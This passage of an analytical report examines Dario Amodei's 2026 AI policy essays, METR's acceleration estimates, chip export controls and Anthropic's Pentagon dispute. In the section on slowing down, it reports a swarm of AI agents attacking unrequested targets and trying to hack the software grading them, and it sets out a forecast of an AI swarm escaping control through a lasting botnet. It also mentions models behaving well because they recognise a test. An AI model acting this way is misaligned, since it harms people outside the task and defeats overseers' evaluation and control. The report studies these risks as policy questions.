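Amodei did not propose anything stricter. He wrote that the most powerful systems might one day be less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials that could be made into a weapon, and would then threaten humanity as well as public safety. That would call for more aggressive rules, "perhaps relatively soon", but he didn't want to propose them before the evidence supported them. Nothing he proposed in the essay would slow the whole industry, although *When AI builds itself*, a company report from the same month, had said the world should be able to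 do so.

### The jobs proposals

Anthropic published two policy frameworks with the essay, one on testing models and one on job losses. It said it was prepared to back the job-loss framework with significant funding, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

Amodei proposed different remedies depending on how severe job losses became. He said governments should first collect better data, since they have access to some that Anthropic lacks. They could then try to slow job losses with tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, grants for training, and wage insurance. If someone moved from a job paying $80,000 to one paying $60,000, wage insurance would cover some or all of the difference, making it less painful to start again in a new field. If AI permanently lowered the demand for labour, he thought a large share of workers would probably need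 long-term income support, such as a universal basic income.

He suggested paying for this with taxes on the relevant companies or a higher tax on capital gains. The capital gains tax would fall on Anthropic's founders and staff, whose shares had become extremely valuable, so he was proposing it against his own financial interest. He accepted that the incentives would make the economy less efficient, because he expected AI to make it grow so fast that sharing the gains would become harder than producing them. The proposal's weak point is its timing, because legislators rarely spend heavily on a problem that doesn't yet appear in national figures, and the following month Anthropic's own head of economics found no significant effect on the US labour market.

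Jobs then became less prominent again. The September essay lists economic disruption last among the risks, and none of the five principles Amodei proposed in November concerns it.

### The call to slow down

In July, Amodei signed a public statement asking for government help to build the means of slowing AI, in case that became necessary. On 12 September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing AI had become necessary, and gave two reasons.

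One was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. Left unchecked, this could progress faster than people's ability to understand and control the results.

The other was an incident in July involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of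 damage.

In 2023 he had told senators that the dangers of autonomous AI were too abstract to easily make policy for. Now he described one such danger with a mechanism and a time frame, between March and September 2027. In this scenario the AI would escape control through cyberattacks, which combined loss of control and cyberattacks, two risks he had previously discussed separately.

Amodei gave no calculation for the 6 to 12 months. The forecast assumes that AI becomes much more capable while its alignment and companies' precautions stay about the same. Every company had good reason to tighten its precautions after July, so the forecast is best read as a warning about what could happen if nobody acts. Hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would also be less severe than mass death or a lasting loss of human control. But a botnet that nobody could remove would be a step towards that loss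 of control, and Amodei expected the scale of damage to keep growing after that.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and committed Anthropic to this step at once.
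- Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would require the government's support.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He defined pacing as companies taking enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm it, rather than stopping training.

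### Why 2026 and not 2023

Amodei still thought the 2023 proposals for a pause had made little sense. He argued that nobody could say what they would do with the extra time, because the models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. But he considered the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine" of evidence about what goes wrong and how to prevent it. He believed that one or two extra years before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger.

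This explanation is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's history. Its researchers argued in 2021 that it made sense to start alignment research on the models they had, and Amodei said much the same in 2022. If those models were worth building a company around, they must have been more informative than the comparison to bacteria implies. Amodei could answer that a month of work teaches far more now, which is probably true. But he also wrote that more time for public debate was surely good, and the public could have used that time in 2023 too.

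The explanation also doesn't account for January 2026, when Amodei rejected slowing down even though Anthropic's experiments had already given researchers plenty to study. He rejected it because he thought rivals would carry on and nobody could enforce an agreement. His September plan addresses part of that objection, since embedded evaluators could check whether companies in democracies were keeping their promises. It doesn't solve the problem of China, which may be why he expected some of the steps to be much harder than others.

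### Whether AI research was really speeding up

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card, or safety report, that seemed to undercut his first reason. In it, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card put the speedup at 1.5 times or more.

Amodei had claimed only that the pace was faster, however, not that it had doubled. Doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when overall progress runs, or seems about to run, at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

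METR, which estimates how long a task AI can complete, published more evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It compared the recent and earlier growth of a benchmark index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number.

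| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's own estimate |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, later that autumn | About 1.7 times | Benchmark index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, benchmark index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) | Includes unreleased models |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (range 1.3–3) | All the evidence METR saw |
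| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 times | Benchmarks |

The last figure comes from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), which adds that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison.

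METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the speedup. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, although Lorica reports that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential material, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the cofounder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the decision in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it made METR's work harder to check, but gave a reason that is both sensible and commercially convenient: explaining the speedup would show rivals how to go faster.

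The estimates rose as they included newer and unreleased models, which Amodei, unlike the public, could see in September. His claim therefore looks better supported in November than when he made it, at least for Anthropic. The evidence for the rest of the industry is thinner because METR examined only one company.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, drew a more alarming conclusion from it. A model's abilities depend on the computation used to train it and on the methods used. If training computation grows no faster than before, methods must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. She assumed that the two matter equally, so that progress on methods is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With computing power unchanged, doubling that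 progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. She raised her estimate to about ten times the labour because the easiest ideas run out sooner when everyone works faster.

Anthropic's staff had reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra found the match surprisingly close, but it adds little because METR considered the polls very weak evidence. She concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold, which Anthropic had said in its prospectus it "may imminently meet". She also concluded that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she called that extrapolation naive.

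In June, Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, had called the company's claims about self-improvement a "bait and switch". Futurism quotes him as saying that Anthropic had shown only faster coding, entirely under human control. He was still right about human control in November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that people still directed the research and used AI mostly as an assistant. But METR measured how fast the models improved rather than how much code they wrote, and the faster coding does seem to have led to faster progress.

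### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the week before the September essay and warned that AI could kill everyone. He accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon's widely read post had brought safety concerns into the mainstream and so prepared a friendly audience for Amodei.

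Little evidence suggests that Coxon's resignation prompted the essay. Amodei gave two other reasons for writing it, and a chief executive rarely drafts a plan for his whole industry in a few days. The resignation may still have affected when he published it.

The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) was sceptical of Coxon. It argued that alarm about AI had become a route to celebrity, and that someone with inside knowledge should explain which decisions had endangered people and give the evidence. The request for specifics is fair. The suggestion about motives is weaker, because NDTV reported that Coxon left before his shares in the company had vested, and he withdrew from an event with Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon that would have given him more publicity.

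### Support from rivals, refusal from governments

Alberto reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's September proposal soon after he published it, and that Altman said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Many people had expected less agreement. In June, Scientific American had quoted a prediction that Musk "would never slow down".

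But a company gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down until someone else acts. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). That pace shows little sign of a slowdown, though it doesn't prove Hassabis was insincere, since a company can release models and still take care over them.

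The plan's second and third steps depend on governments, and Trump refused. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, according to Alberto. The Indian Express reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had been attacking Amodei's warnings for more than a year, also opposed the slowdown.

China's *Global Times*, a state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The accusation had some basis, because Amodei wanted Chinese cooperation on safety while continuing to deny China advanced chips. A government has reason to suspect a trap when the rival asking it to slow down is also restricting its supplies. Alberto took this as a sign that the plan would fail, because neither Washington nor Beijing wanted it.

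### The November essay

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The details below come partly from summaries in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess a frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release |
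| Testing and auditing | Let the government block training, internal use or release after mandatory tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders employee-like access to each company |
| Speed limits on self-improvement | Keep a new model out of research on its successors for 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | Make companies meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further |

In June he wanted a power to block a model's deployment if tests showed unacceptable risk. The November version also covers training and internal use, which makes sense if the danger is now a model that helps build the next one inside a company, because blocking public release would come too late to prevent that.

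Amodei also opposed any federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter laws. Mowshowitz quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that compliance shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by carelessness. A company that wanted rules for its own convenience would probably have taken the opposite position on both points.

He compared the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from getting out of control. People would have time to study a new model before it helped build another, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker reports that he considered full self-improvement, with no people in the process, "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. Existing models couldn't do it yet, but might be able to soon.

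Anthropic had already adopted its own wait of only 14 days, compared with 60 to 90 days in the legal proposal. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* took the difference as a sign of investors' pressure on AI companies, while Amodei said the company might lengthen its wait over time. Three unreleased Anthropic models finished training in July, August–September and September–October, so a new one was finishing roughly every one to two months. If that rate continues, a model held back for 14 days would still have plenty of time to help with the next one. A wait of 60 to 90 days would often last until the next model had finished training, so the legal proposal would constrain Anthropic far more than its voluntary rule does.

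Safety research is exempt from the 14-day rule, but it is hard to separate from research that makes models more capable. For example, Anthropic's alignment training in 2022 also improved its models' results on almost every language test it ran.

Anthropic had also taken larger voluntary steps. It had postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, delayed full internal use of another model, and paused general releases of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay, which freed staff to find and fix over 18,000 security issues. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

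### Odds, and the refusal to stop

Amodei began the November essay by rejecting the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train their models and what safeguards societies demand, and that people can make it very small with the right choices.

He had told Axios 14 months earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going really badly. The two statements are compatible. Suppose the risk is 2% if people choose well and 40% if they choose badly, and both are equally likely. The overall risk is then 21% (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40%), even though the outcome still depends on what people choose. His argument is therefore a good reason not to treat such a number as fate, but it gives him little reason to stop giving one. He doesn't say how likely he thinks careful choices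 are. He does tell readers that such choices would make AI safe, but Mowshowitz complained that he asserts this more than he argues for it.

Amodei also continued to call stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe development was possible.

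The word "undesirable" goes further than *When AI builds itself*, which said in June that Anthropic would expect to slow or temporarily stop if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that everyone joined, including China, because the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause that leaves them out. He also asked how Anthropic would recognise that it could no longer build AI safely, and the essay's promise to stop is worth little without an answer.

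### The share sale

Suspicion about Anthropic's planned share sale began before the September essay. Scientific American pointed out that *When AI builds itself* appeared days after the company had confidentially filed to go public, and that sceptics saw startling announcements as a business strategy. Futurism argued that a slowdown would "cement Anthropic's dominance", because the company had just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI company. After the listing, on 1 December, Hot Air accused Amodei of seeking rules that people connected with Anthropic would enforce.

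The dates don't fit well with the charge that he was talking up the share price. The prospectus played down catastrophe, and his most demanding proposals came eleven days after the shares began trading. It also costs money to delay a model and pause releases. But investors didn't obviously mind. Global News reported that the shares rose about 10% on the day of the November essay, after falling below their offer price the week before.

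The charge that Anthropic wants to preserve its lead is harder to dismiss. A rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front, whatever its motives. The Blaze added that large companies can bear the cost of regulation more easily than new ones. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, made a similar complaint about the November essay and called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but said nothing about aligning the officials who would have the power to switch it off (Freedom Bunker quotes both remarks). However, the company that gains most from self-improvement would lose most from a limit on it, and METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic gains a great deal.

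METR's record is some evidence against Hot Air's fear that evaluators would be tame. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, although AI companies give it free use of their models. Two weeks before the listing, it announced that Anthropic, whose chief executive wanted everyone to slow down, had roughly doubled the speed of its AI development. But Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence the public could see. Mowshowitz thought the promise of employee-like access had already weakened in practice, partly because companies have secrets to protect.

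### Those who wanted a full stop

Other critics thought Amodei had asked for too little. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that a driver heading for a cliff should "hit the brakes", not just slow down.

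Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, objected to the speed limit itself. He thought a wait of 60 to 90 days would still let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement, and that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". His argument has some support, because a waiting period delays each new model's contribution but lets researchers keep using the previous model, which may already be speeding them up a good deal.

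Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that makes forecasts about AI, questioned whether testing could work at all. They argued that nobody knows how to determine reliably how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time could let companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". Amodei has described the same difficulty, noting that a capable model may behave well because it recognises the test. He answers that evaluators inside a company can watch how it trains a model as well as how the model scores. They would probably catch more that way, but would still be using methods he considers immature.

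Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with much of the November essay but doubted that Anthropic would act on it. In a post reproduced by Common Dreams, he wrote that the company's lobbyists had so far supported one federal bill, which did none of what Amodei was now proposing. Amodei has said he intends to make passing the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested that someone write the strong bill the essay describes and publicly ask whether Anthropic supports it.

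## Statements on authoritarian states and the seizure of power

*Core Views*, Anthropic's statement of March 2023, mentioned the seizure of power only in a phrase about "power structures". By January 2026 Amodei counted it among his main categories of risk. Over that period he continued to argue, with little change, that democracies must lead in AI and that nobody should sell China the chips it needs to catch up. But he had also begun to warn about democratic governments. In February 2026 he refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the department blacklisted the company.

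### The coalition and the chips

In 2023, Amodei asked the Senate to keep the AI supply chain out of adversaries' hands. His optimistic October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, made this part of a larger strategy in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, build AI quickly and delay its rivals' access to chips and chip-making machines. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

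Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that seemed to rival American ones at a much lower cost, and some people concluded that US export controls on chips had failed. Amodei argued instead, in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that the releases made the controls "even more existentially important than they were a week ago", as quoted by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology.

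He reasoned that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the steady fall in training costs. Companies spend such savings on training better models, so efficiency doesn't reduce their demand for chips. He thought building AI smarter than almost all people would take millions of chips. If China could get them, there would be two AI powers, and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might lead alone, perhaps for a long time, because AI can help build better AI.

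In a *ChinaTalk* interview published on 5 February (Schneider, 2025), Amodei said that three to five American companies had been able to build models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company now could too.

Anthropic's witnesses made the case to Congress in more economic terms. In his House testimony that June, Clark (2025) warned that without strong controls the data centres for training frontier models might move overseas, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. He pointed out that the US share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. This argument is about industrial strength and does not depend on China being authoritarian.

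### Money from the Gulf

In July 2025 Wired published a leaked message in which Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it. But he argued that the region had at least $100 billion to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money. He called "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business on. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined Anthropic's next funding round that September.

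He distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it computing power. He still opposed building very large AI data centres in the Gulf, and wanted investors who would get a financial return but no control. This fits his view of the danger, since a shareholder without control can't order a model to spy on anyone. But such an investor could still have influence, because a company that needs its money again has a reason not to offend it.

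The message is useful evidence because Amodei didn't write it for publication. He told his staff much the same thing about authoritarian governments and data centres as he told the public six months later, so his fear was probably sincere. He was also willing to compromise on part of his position when the company needed capital.

### Nuclear weapons for North Korea

At Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). The Trump administration was then considering allowing such exports. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published six days later, Amodei extended the comparison to mock the argument that America "wins" when the world runs on American technology, likening it to boasting that the missile casings were made by Boeing.

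Amodei's comparison of selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons is exaggerated. A nuclear weapon is dangerous immediately, while a chip has many harmless uses and brings its buyer only somewhat closer to an AI that doesn't exist yet. Timing is a better argument for his position. He thought China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that somebody would very probably build powerful AI within those years. If he was right on both points, selling chips in 2026 would give up the advantage when it mattered most.

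### Why AI could free rulers from needing people

The argument in the January essay begins with a limit on present-day dictators. They need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people will refuse to do something monstrous. AI systems that simply obeyed would remove that limit. Amodei described four tools that worried him most:

- **Autonomous weapons:** a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and follow every citizen around.
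- **Surveillance:** AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly.
- **Propaganda:** an AI agent that had known someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions.
- **Strategy:** a "virtual Bismarck" could plan diplomacy, war and the use of the other tools.

He then ranked the actors who might use them.

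| Actor, in order of severity | Why he worries | What limits the danger |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese Communist Party | Second only to the United States in AI, and already runs a high-tech surveillance state | Too few advanced chips |
| Democracies competitive in AI | So few people can operate the tools that a government could get around its own safeguards | Laws and norms, some of which are eroding |
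| Other non-democratic countries with large data centres | Could seize the data centres and the AI running in them | Cannot develop frontier models themselves |
| AI companies | Have the models, the expertise and influence over millions of users | Lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure |

An obedient drone army would free a president, as much as a dictator, from needing willing soldiers. Amodei therefore wanted democracies to use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He called mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home entirely illegitimate, but didn't think existing law was enough to prevent them. For instance, the US government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the constitution, and AI could use the recordings to map citizens' loyalties.

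Amodei found autonomous weapons harder to judge, because Ukraine relies on drones for its defense and Taiwan might have to. His main fear was "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", which would let a handful of people run an army without anyone else's cooperation.

Amodei argued that nuclear weapons might not protect other countries from conquest, because powerful AI might locate submarines or disable the satellites that detect a launch, and because a takeover by surveillance and propaganda might never present a clear moment to retaliate. He thought other defences would work only if countries had AI of comparable power. Since each generation of AI can help to build the next, whoever leads may be able to pull further ahead. He therefore concluded that an authoritarian country must not be the first to build powerful AI.

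### The dispute with the Defense Department

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports Anthropic's account that the department demanded in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The disagreement began four months before Amodei published his January 2026 essay, which warned about both subjects.

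Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, gives the dates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 27 February to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In early March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. By then, President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using the company's products.

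Anthropic sued in two courts, because the department had relied on two different laws.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government was punishing the company for criticising it in public. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the evidence included an internal department memo that had raised the company's risk level because of its dealings with the press.

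In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in Lin's case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind this designation covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but thought them irrelevant. It reasoned that the company might design Claude not to perform functions the department thought it had paid for (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply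 chain risk*).

The courts also disagreed about the department's motive, although they worked from the same basic facts. Lin found that the department had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the Washington majority thought it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. Together, the rulings let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but block the wider ban. Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

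On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its supporters included Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided.

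On the same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He complained that its terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The prohibitions he described are much broader than the two restrictions in the court's opinion. The same article cites a CNBC report that, even after the talks collapsed, the military used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran, so Anthropic's models had clearly been useful for war.

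### What the refusal cost

The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, about 1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. The company feared a far larger loss from other customers. As a party to the lawsuit, it estimated that the designation could cost it billions of dollars (Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*). The success of its share offering suggests that Anthropic could bear the cost, but it couldn't have known that in February.

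Anthropic's refusal to sign is better evidence of conviction than any of the essays, because the company could have kept the customer by signing. It is stronger evidence that Anthropic fears surveillance than that it fears robot armies. On autonomous weapons, the company argued that current models weren't reliable enough, a technical objection that might disappear as models improve.

The department also had a serious argument of principle, that private suppliers shouldn't dictate how the military operates. Amodei himself lists AI companies among those who might gain too much power, and voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. The best reply is that Anthropic only declined to sell something, and the department was free to buy from a competitor. That reply would be weaker if one company's models became so much better than the rest that the military couldn't do without them.

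Opponents also used Anthropic's warnings against it. According to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, a Trump-aligned think tank cited the company's statements about the threats that frontier models pose when it urged the court not to rehear the case.

### The June 2026 proposals

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei asked for laws on both of the disputed subjects, though he did not mention the dispute. Amodei proposed that:

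- Autonomous weapons, and any system directing them, should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Judges or a legal panel might hold an off switch, or developers might train the systems to seek out legitimate authority.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home at all, including for policing.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying the personal data that companies hold and analysing it in bulk, which is currently legal.
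- Anyone facing government action, such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The third proposal explains why "all lawful uses" didn't satisfy Amodei, who thinks some mass surveillance is still lawful. The first proposal, that weapons be trained to refuse unlawful orders, would be awkward for the Pentagon, since the appeals court had accepted the Pentagon's worry about a model that refuses tasks because of how its developer trained it.

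He was vaguer about companies. He wrote that the East India Company had acquired some of the powers of a state, and that it would be unsafe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies. As an example of a check, he gave Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose power over the company is uncertain.

He again proposed a coalition of democracies, this time in more detail. Its members would share chips, deny them to adversaries, and help defend one another with drones and cyberdefences. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards like the ones he wanted at home. In 2024 he had written far less about how members should treat their own citizens. He hoped the whole world would eventually join.

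### Whether democracies must lead

The argument about obedience is fairly convincing. The move from there to a race with China is more doubtful, because it assumes that a lead in AI turns into domination. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls this assumption "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how large the lead must be, in which abilities and for how long, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances would stop mattering.

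Amodei gave a partial answer in June, when he wrote that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. But by his own estimate, DeepSeek was less than a year behind in January 2025. A gap of months would be decisive only if AI improved itself so quickly that the gap kept widening. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control its AI in that case, and Amodei himself fears that such self-improvement could outrun human control.

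His best reply is that withholding chips gives the leader time to be careful. This argument makes sense for export controls. It is a weaker justification for building quickly, and it works only if the leading companies spend the extra time on safety while competing with one another.

Critics of the January essay had already objected that such a strategy intensifies the race it is meant to win, and some of Amodei's language makes that more likely. He wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and suggests that people may not be able to accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a plan to overthrow the Chinese government, and conclude that China must build powerful AI as fast as possible. Amodei could answer that China is trying to catch up anyway, and Bauschard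 himself agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but the threat can still make a rival try harder.

The Decoder described the June coalition as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". The label is fair, but it doesn't refute Amodei, because the Cold War also produced arms control treaties. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes the more specific objection that the dangers he describes would not stop at the coalition's borders. It calls for the United Nations to develop ways of verifying AI safety that could work between rivals. Amodei's coalition could in principle grow to include every country, but those that joined late would have had no part in writing the rules.

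As for commercial interests, Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed how the race should be run. The export controls he supports hold back Chinese competitors. But he claimed at Davos that Anthropic had almost never lost a business contract to a Chinese model, and if so, that protection was worth little to the company at the time. His position also antagonised Nvidia, an investor in Anthropic. Commercial self-interest explains his support for export controls better than it explains Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

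### Talking to China while withholding chips

In January 2026, Amodei was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but in his September essay he proposed trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments on slowing down. At the start of that essay, he listed the main risks as loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption, but did not include the seizure of power. In the next paragraph, he cited authoritarian states as a reason not to give up building AI.

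In November Amodei summarised the plan as coordinating with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed the September agreement between the United States and China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

The two halves of this policy can support each other. A country with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken, and both governments would lose from an AI that nobody controls. But China may have little reason to agree. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States will need "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual one. Amodei's version keeps the chip controls even if China cooperates, so it offers China no relief from them in return for slowing down.

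Amodei's language may also make cooperation harder. Falcucci's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, listed the September essay's terms for China and a Chinese lead, among them "grave danger" and "militarily existential". Falcucci accepted that the export controls might be sound, but he thought the two sides would find it easier to agree on what everyone stood to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union had in the arms talks that Amodei cited.

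## Safety policies, model reports and positions on legislation as a check on the statements

Anthropic lost a customer by refusing the Pentagon's terms, so the refusal is better evidence of what the company fears than an essay is. Its safety policy, its reports on new models and its positions on particular bills offer a similar check, because each can delay a product, make it more expensive to run or annoy a politician. The dangers rank differently in these documents than in Amodei's essays. Biological weapons clearly come first, automated AI research appears earlier than it does in the speeches, and job losses hardly appear. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind, yet in September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, which looks like the plainest contradiction in the record.

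### The pledge of 2023

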